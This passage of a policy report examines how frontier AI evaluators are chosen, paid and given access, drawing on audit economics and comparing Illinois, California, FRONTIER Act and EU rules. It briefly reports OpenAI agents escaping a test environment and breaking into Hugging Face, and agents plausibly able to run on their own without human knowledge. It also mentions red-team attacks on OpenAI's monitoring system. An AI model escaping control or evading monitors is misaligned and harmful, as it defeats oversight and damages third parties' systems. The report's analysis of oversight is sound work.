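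Rotation also removes auditors just when they have learned where to look. Duflo and colleagues suggest that if auditors need a long time to understand a client, an oversight body should assign them for more than one year. This could make auditors independent without replacing them so often.

### When nobody can repeat the measurement

Back-checks were practical in Gujarat because taking and analysing an auditor's samples cost only about 20,000 rupees. Any competent laboratory could repeat the readings a few days later, and the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. But many safety audits look for rare faults or end in a judgement, such as whether an AI system will behave safely after its release. A second opinion on such an audit may cost as much as the first and be no more reliable.

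This most weakens the remedies that depend on catching cover-ups. If the external auditor in the heater example found only one hidden fault in ten, the fine for a dishonest inspector would have to rise from 200 to 450, even if the auditor visited every company. Secretly varied pay becomes more expensive too. If the oversight body discovers one cover-up in twenty instead of one in five, the average premium in the two-level scheme rises from 45 to 180. Heavy fines would also fall on honest inspectors who had missed the fault.

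Paying auditors for accuracy can discourage honesty if the only way to measure accuracy is to ask another auditor. Suppose an auditor has found a subtle fault that a second auditor would notice only 30% of the time. If both earn a bonus for agreeing, the first has a 30% chance of earning it by reporting the fault and a 70% chance by staying silent. Auditors who want the bonus will report what they expect their colleagues to report.

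An alternative is to test auditors on faults that the oversight body knows about. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 theoretical proposal by David Rahman, in which the oversight body secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For heaters, it could fit a bad valve in one of the samples. An inspector who fails to report the valve is either incompetent or dishonest, and either should worry the oversight body. The company must not know which sample has the bad valve, or it could warn the inspector. An inspector who passes the test might still miss kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant.

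Random assignment and central payment do not require a second measurement, so they should be easier to transfer to other kinds of audit. They stop a firm from choosing a lenient auditor or dismissing a strict one, whatever the auditor has to judge. The experiment in which professional auditors imagined who had hired them supports this, but it was hypothetical. Gujarat introduced the two changes together with back-checks, so it is uncertain how much they would achieve alone. If nobody can check an auditor's work, the auditor may still accept a bribe or skip tests to save effort, even on a fixed fee.

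Whistleblowers may matter more when outsiders cannot measure safety, because an internal email or test record can prove what a firm knew even if nobody can repeat the test. Separate regulators can also help, even if nobody measures safety a second time, as long as each has enough expertise to judge its own part.

Random assignment needs a large enough pool of auditors. Gujarat had 34 audit firms working in the second year of the experiment. If only three auditors understand a technology, a company can win favor with all three before one is assigned. An auditor who hopes for a later job or consulting contract with the company still has a reason to please it, even if a central fund pays for the audit.

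## How evaluators of frontier AI are chosen, paid and given access

Random assignment like Gujarat's would be difficult in frontier AI because there are few outside evaluators and most have their own speciality. Developers choose which evaluators to give access to.

### Who the evaluators are

The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help and whether they might act against their developers' wishes. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Apollo Research investigates whether models secretly work against their developers. Transluce, another nonprofit, studies behaviours such as deception and manipulation, and SecureBio tests models' abilities in biology. Redwood Research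 has joined METR in several investigations.

Some evaluators are businesses. Irregular tests models' hacking abilities, Vals AI measures how well they do tasks from particular industries, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside them. Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, tests safeguards and checks whether models behave as intended.

These evaluators are much smaller than the developers, which employ thousands of people. CNBC (2026) reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and that Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026. More money won't quickly solve this. Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the funds it had raised.

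The developer decides which evaluators to invite and negotiates what they will examine and for how long. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who work at its offices. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These are sensible grounds, but an outsider couldn't easily tell whether OpenAI had rejected someone for being too critical.

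### Who pays them

METR relies on donors. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC compares this with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, although the commitments may be spread over several years. METR says on its donation page that it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

METR accepts help in kind. An early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it nonpublic access and credits for computing power. Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks.

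Anthropic pays Faculty directly. Anthropic said on its blog that the work was too important and urgent to wait for a better system, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, also favours a pool funded by companies and governments. Vals AI raised $40 million in a funding round in August 2026.

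An evaluator that charges nothing can still lose access by displeasing a developer. In DeAngelo's theory, an auditor protects its future fees. For METR, the equivalent is access to models that are otherwise unavailable outside the company, which it needs for much of the work its donors support. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told CalMatters that evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

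### Short visits and rushed tests

Before the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked to short deadlines. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its public release but received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

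METR has sometimes had much more access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in spring 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. Developers' control over access has not prevented METR from publishing unwelcome findings, although outsiders can't know what it would have written with guaranteed access.

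The most prominent investigation followed an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for this work. The investigators initially had two days on site and eventually had six, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

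OpenAI also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed nonpublic information, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays a Reuters investigation. The researchers said that their main conclusions stayed the same. The published report still revealed its central finding, which was how large the attack had been.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months and use some of its own systems. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that his company would follow and offered evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI later said that assessors should have "editorial independence".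 Anthropic soon named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator but had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened. The Reuters account, published in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, also describes a contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

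Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

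Developers fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to a rival. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Developers have discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and banning evaluators from working at two developers at once. The ban would protect secrets but leave even fewer evaluators available. Watching evaluators could discourage employees from speaking to them frankly.

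### The terms at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. They also need expertise, enough access and the freedom to publish.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly on a par with what its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological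 weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners get their authority from the state and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

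### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly subvert human control. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which measure whether models behave as intended. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and is still negotiating a second assessment, which would cover the company's monitoring. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers analyse and debug models during training, and its findings are mainly for those researchers.

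The terms differ considerably from METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's announcement set out their own conditions.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Evidence | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Code, data, training results and model versions needed to test four agreed claims | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
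| Conversations with staff | Much as between colleagues, except on excluded subjects | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential evidence | A report without results on internal-only models, and with redactions of nonpublic information |

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research can suggest further people to interview, but if employees outside the approved group approach its assessors, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

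Before Apollo Research can publish what employees say, it must also either establish the fact independently or obtain a formal statement from OpenAI, according to the rule the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to give a statement, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Transluce can ask for more access as it goes along, and it plans to publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, but Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public would therefore not learn from Transluce about a dangerous fault in one of those models, even though they may be OpenAI's most capable.

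Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots". They could tell an evaluator what to ask, which Grossman's house buyer does not know. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said that assessors would have "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

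Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR proposed in October. METR also asked developers in that proposal to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. METR said evaluators should ideally have much the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

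### What a redaction can hide

Developers have good reasons to redact some evidence, such as instructions that would help an attacker. But evidence of a risk may also be a trade secret, so it is hard to tell whether a redaction hides a serious weakness or only a harmless secret. Readers can judge redactions better if evaluators can say which ones they consider unjustified and are willing to displease the developers by doing so.

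Redactions have already removed important evidence. When METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it disclosed that "some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted". Mowshowitz quotes this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and says the missing material included an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR still published its conclusion that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but readers had to take part of the reasoning on trust.

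METR says that for a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each place where this nonpublic evidence influenced its conclusions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 8 October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before published a letter to the company's safety leadership. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

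Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

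The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for a different reason, accessing an executive's email. She said she had previously needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it when she no longer did. All three researchers questioned OpenAI's explanations and warned that the dismissals would frighten their former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

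The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. It says an investigation found that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders say the breach went beyond what the letter described. They agreed with the letter's call to preserve the ability to monitor advanced models, and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors.

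Neither side has published the communications at issue, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals. Whichever account is true, an employee could reasonably become more cautious with evaluators. Even if OpenAI is right, its staff need to know what they may share, especially those whose job includes talking to evaluators. After OpenAI announced its assessors in November, Korbak wrote that the company was quietly retreating from Altman's promise of employee-like access.

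### Known conflicts of interest

The clearest contractual conflict of interest involves Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture's subsidiary Faculty to evaluate models, while another part of Accenture works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that the companies did not mention the potential conflict in their press releases. This promotional work resembles the consulting that audit firms sold to their clients, because Anthropic could quietly reduce it after an unwelcome report. Nobody has shown that Anthropic has done so or threatened to.

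Contracts can also prevent an evaluator from disclosing a conflict. In January 2025, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, said it had made a mistake by not being more open about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement until around the launch of a model that did well on the test.

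The most common conflict of interest among evaluators is that they depend on access that developers can withdraw. METR has acknowledged that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of computing power gave it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Developers and evaluators can each hold equity in the other. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, bought a small stake in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, in 2025. According to Mowshowitz, The Information has reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that hopes for such an offer has a reason to please the developer, but Goodfire's reported refusal suggests that it had other priorities.

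People also move between evaluators and developers. Barnes worked at two developers before she founded METR, and Balesni worked at Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI. Such moves give evaluators useful knowledge of how developers work, but they may lead evaluators to see developers as future employers. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

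Evaluators and developers can also share funders. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Coefficient Giving has also supported Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for many of its grants, was an early investor in Anthropic. This link is indirect and would matter mainly if evaluators believed that criticising Anthropic could cost them a grant.

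Many of these people also know each other. Korbak and Balesni led an influential 2025 paper on monitoring AI reasoning. Their co-authors included Barnes, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo Research has published several studies with OpenAI, including one that tested OpenAI's methods for preventing models from scheming. An evaluator may find it awkward to criticise a friend's work or a method it helped to develop. But friendship with a developer's safety researchers doesn't necessarily make an evaluator loyal to the company, and those researchers may want a critical report more than anyone.

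### No documented case of bribery

No public account of these arrangements documents an AI evaluator taking a bribe or deliberately suppressing a finding to protect a developer. Epoch AI kept quiet about who had funded a test, not about its results. The redactions in METR's report came from Anthropic, and METR told its readers about them. If an evaluator publishes the limits of the scope it agreed with a developer, that agreement is not a secret deal to avoid looking for faults.

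As with other certifiers, the lack of documented cases of collusion is only weak evidence that none has occurred. But a developer also has less need to bribe its evaluators if it can choose them, limit what they see and redact their evidence.

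## What AI audit laws and proposals do about the auditor's independence

Anthropic and OpenAI negotiate the terms of each assessment, and an evaluator that objects can only turn down the work. A law could give auditors a right to see evidence and let someone other than the developer choose them. In 2026, Illinois, California and Connecticut passed laws on outside audits of AI, and members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that covers outside evaluation. The laws, the bill and the code all normally let the developer choose the auditor.

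Several of the laws and proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems against a safety standard. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit and continuing assessment by an IVO.

| | Illinois | California | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer |
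| Who pays? | The developer, but not by result | The developer, but not by result | The developer, but not by result | The developer | Not specified |
| Who receives the full report? | The developer | The developer | The developer and probably the Commerce Department | The developer and the Commerce Department, at the same time | The developer, which passes available reports to the EU's AI Office |
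| Who checks the auditor? | No special body | A state agency, mainly after complaints | No special body | The Commerce Department | No special body, but the AI Office can evaluate a model itself |
| What does a false report cost the auditor? | The law's fines fall on developers | Removal from the state register, or loss of IVO status | The bill's fines fall on developers | Loss of its licence | No special penalty |

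### A compulsory audit in Illinois

The Illinois law, SB 315, requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Each developer must publish a safety framework, but the law largely lets it decide what risks to accept. An honest auditor could therefore give a clean report to a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework.

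Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Because Anthropic bought a small stake in Goodfire, Goodfire presumably could not audit Anthropic, but it could still audit Anthropic's rival OpenAI. The developer also may not make the auditor's pay depend on the audit's result. This prohibits the crudest side deals, but an auditor could still fear losing future fees, which is the source of pressure in DeAngelo's theory.

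The auditor has a right to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, which is more than most evaluators have had. But the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Although these limits protect trade secrets, they weaken the auditor's position in a dispute. A test record is hard information as long as the auditor can show it to others. If the auditor has to describe it from memory, the developer can dispute the description.

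The finished report goes to the developer, which must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The copy it sends the state is also redacted, so officials cannot easily check whether the redactions were justified. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so it should at least exist if the state's attorney general later sues.

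A column in The Korea Times (2026) objects that Illinois created no licence, registry or disciplinary board for these auditors. The auditors only need to show competence, follow accepted auditing standards and have access to experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of suitable firms, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. A bill in the New York State Senate would partly fill this kind of gap by having a state office accredit verifiers if they have enough expertise and can deal with conflicts of interest.

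Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developer covered by the audit rule, $3 million is 0.6% of yearly revenue. Avoiding such small fines gives a developer little reason to bribe its auditor, although it may also want to avoid bad publicity or lawsuits. An auditor that files a false report would mainly risk damage to its reputation and ordinary claims for fraud or negligence.

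### A register and a designation in California

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which creates a designation for expert auditors, and AB 1405, which creates a register for a wider group. Neither law requires frontier developers to be audited. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 a voluntary framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she expects more compulsory audits to follow.

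The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an independent verification organization (IVO) and how it can lose that status. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the developer it audits. It must not depend on the developer for its operations or management, and its financial relationships must not affect its judgement. The law doesn't limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one client.

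The accounting profession's international ethics code requires extra safeguards if an audit firm earns more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for two years in a row. An independent verification organization (IVO) that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%, and there may not be enough developers for more than one such IVO.

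Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and changes in its governance and funding. These reports could reveal a growing dependence on one developer, but they don't have to include findings about any particular model. The agency can withdraw the designation for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records or conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity.

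AB 1405 is more specific about conflicts of interest. From 2029, it bars unregistered auditors from checking the controls a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A registered auditor may not review its own work, or audit a company if another business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The rule on business relationships might prevent a firm like Accenture from auditing Anthropic's compliance with state law while promoting its products. Reasonable payment for the audit itself does not count as a conflict.

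The law also restricts job moves between developers and auditors, mostly moves from developer to auditor. An auditor may not assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the developer in the previous 12 months. People who carry out an audit may not seek or accept a job with the developer while they are working on it, but they can accept one the day after they finish. Developers could therefore still reward leniency with jobs, as in DeChiara and Schwarz's model. An earlier version of the bill would have prohibited auditors from taking such jobs for 12 months after the audit.

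Auditors have to describe gaps in the evidence or access they had. That would make it harder to disguise a narrow audit as a broad one, but the law only requires them to give the report to the developer. A developer that dislikes the description can keep the report private unless another law requires publication.

Members of the public can report misconduct, and the law bars auditors from punishing employees who do so. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. It has to give the auditor a chance to correct the problem first. The law doesn't require the agency to repeat any auditor's tests, so it depends heavily on insiders coming forward.

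Licensed accountants satisfy the law's independence rules if they follow their profession's rules, and the California Board of Accountancy handles complaints about these accountants. The profession's rules are detailed, but Arthur Andersen was subject to an earlier version when it approved Enron's accounts.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan lists the bill as pending in committee (*US HB9925*, 2026).

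The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would require a yearly audit similar to the one in Illinois. It would apply to frontier developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The audit would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would write regulations setting minimum requirements for that framework.

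The bill is unclear about who sees the full audit report. One passage requires the developer to send the Under Secretary a redacted copy. Another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication, which seems to include the audit report. If the second passage applies, the Under Secretary could check whether the redactions were justified, which Illinois officials may be unable to do.

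The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an IVO. The IVO would judge whether their safety measures are adequate, as well as whether they follow their own rules. It would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, which Transluce's agreement with OpenAI keeps out of the public report.

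An IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not hold back a finished report or rewrite it before the government saw it. The developer could still press for changes to a draft, unless the regulations required IVOs to keep drafts and disclose the developer's comments.

To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give the IVO a reason to report weaknesses it knows about rather than hide them.

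Whether this threat is enough depends on how likely the weakness is to be exposed and how much the IVO depends on one client. If an IVO would lose all of its clients after exposure, as in DeAngelo's argument about size, then for an IVO with four equal clients, honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure were above 25%. Few companies meet the bill's thresholds for the largest developers, so an IVO may have to work for smaller clients too or rely on other income.

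The revocation rule could also encourage defensive reporting. An IVO might list every conceivable weakness and recommend a remedy for each, so that it could later show it had given a warning. The bill defines acceptable safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is largely a matter of judgement, so the Under Secretary would have trouble telling an excessive warning from a sensible one.

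The duty to hire an IVO would begin only after the government had licensed one that could take on clients. If no applicant met both the independence and the expertise requirements, the largest developers would be subject only to the yearly audit.

### Connecticut, the White House accord and the EU code

Connecticut's pilot programme allows its consumer-protection department to approve up to five IVOs. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, certification by an IVO would help companies in court without entirely shielding them from liability. The limit makes it easier for the department to watch each IVO closely. With so few IVOs, developers could find it harder to shop for a lenient one, but the state could also become unwilling to close one that it needs.

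Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company could break its promise by hiring a friendly auditor, or none, without breaking the law.

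Developers can follow the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days as a suitable search. The developer makes the first judgement about whether either exception applies, so one that wanted to avoid scrutiny might offer terms that no good evaluator would accept.

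The AI Act lets the European Commission, which runs the AI Office, evaluate a model if the developer's information is insufficient or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the developer cannot choose these experts, they could play the role of the external auditors in Kofman and Lawarree's model, who check a few cases to keep the ordinary auditors honest. They would need to carry out checks often enough for developers and their evaluators to take the possibility of one seriously.

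### Private regulators and protection from lawsuits

The idea behind IVOs is older than these laws. In 2019, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to meet the government's targets, and would lose their licences if they missed them.

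Supporters of private regulators argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. A private regulator could pay for scarce experts and change its tests without waiting for a new law. But the government would still need some expertise of its own to judge whether a private regulator was doing a good job.

The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in 2025, which he called private governance. A developer that earned a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government would regularly review the private bodies that issued certificates and could revoke their licences for failures such as ignoring violations.

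Fathom, a nonprofit, turned these ideas into model legislation and sponsored SB 813. An early draft of the bill would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The enacted law drops this presumption and makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit.

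Protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to volunteer for audits, but it also makes a false certificate more valuable. Suppose lawsuits would cost a developer 200 on average and a certificate halves that. A finding that prevents certification then costs the developer an extra 100, so the developer would pay up to 100 more to hide it. If the auditor receives only half the value of any bribe, the reward that keeps the auditor honest has to rise by 50.

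Lawsuits can also expose a false certificate by forcing companies to hand over internal documents. Strong legal protection for certified developers would discourage some of the people most likely to look for such evidence. California's final rule avoids most of this problem, but it gives developers less reason to seek an audit.

Scholl, who compared AI audits with credit ratings, objects that competing auditors will favour speed and low cost. This could happen even if no developer wants to hide anything. Suppose one IVO takes 20 working days to test a model, another takes five, and each working day the release is delayed costs the developer $2 million. The faster IVO saves the developer $30 million, which may be far more than either IVO charges. Developers would choose the faster one, and the more thorough IVO would have to cut its tests or lose clients.

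Fathom's model relies on the licence to prevent this. If the government sets a minimum standard and closes IVOs that fall below it, the others can compete only by doing adequate work more efficiently. That is a good answer for faults that show up quickly, but it is less convincing for rare disasters, because an IVO may cut corners for years before anyone notices. The SEC's recognition of credit rating agencies did not stop them from inflating ratings.

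An earlier draft of SB 813 would have given the state more control over the tests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a seven-member commission that would have published a minimum standard and a more demanding one. Various AI safety groups supported that draft, and technology trade associations opposed it. The enacted law drops the commission and instead requires working groups to help identify standards. These groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Developers know a lot about testing but have an interest in standards that are easy to pass.

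### Standards for how auditors work

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that an audit state how much assurance it gives. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should withstand attempts by the company to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

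Such levels could reduce the expectations gap, because readers would know whether an auditor had tried to rule out deliberate concealment. TÜV Rheinland's announced visits to PIP, for example, would belong near the bottom of the scale. But a developer may still prefer a low-level certificate if customers notice only that it has one.

The paper also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers, use standard contracts that prevent a developer from steering the audit away from problems, and observe a cooling-off period before going to work for a developer. It encourages experiments with other ways of paying auditors. Standard contracts could be especially useful for frontier AI, where developers have negotiated very different terms with each evaluator.

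AEF-1 tries to achieve something similar through agreement among evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, wrote this voluntary standard to set minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. An evaluator that alone insists on 20 working days may lose the job to one that accepts four, but if all the qualified evaluators insist on the same minimum, a developer cannot get a rushed evaluation by going elsewhere. A new firm could still win clients by ignoring the standard, unless a law or major customers required it.

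In June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic also called for a law requiring regular assessments by an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic's plan would let the evaluator see the full risk report and publish its own review, including whether it considered the redactions appropriate. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise write what it wanted, even about the developer's conduct during the review. These terms are stronger than those in Illinois, where the developer publishes the report and decides what to redact.

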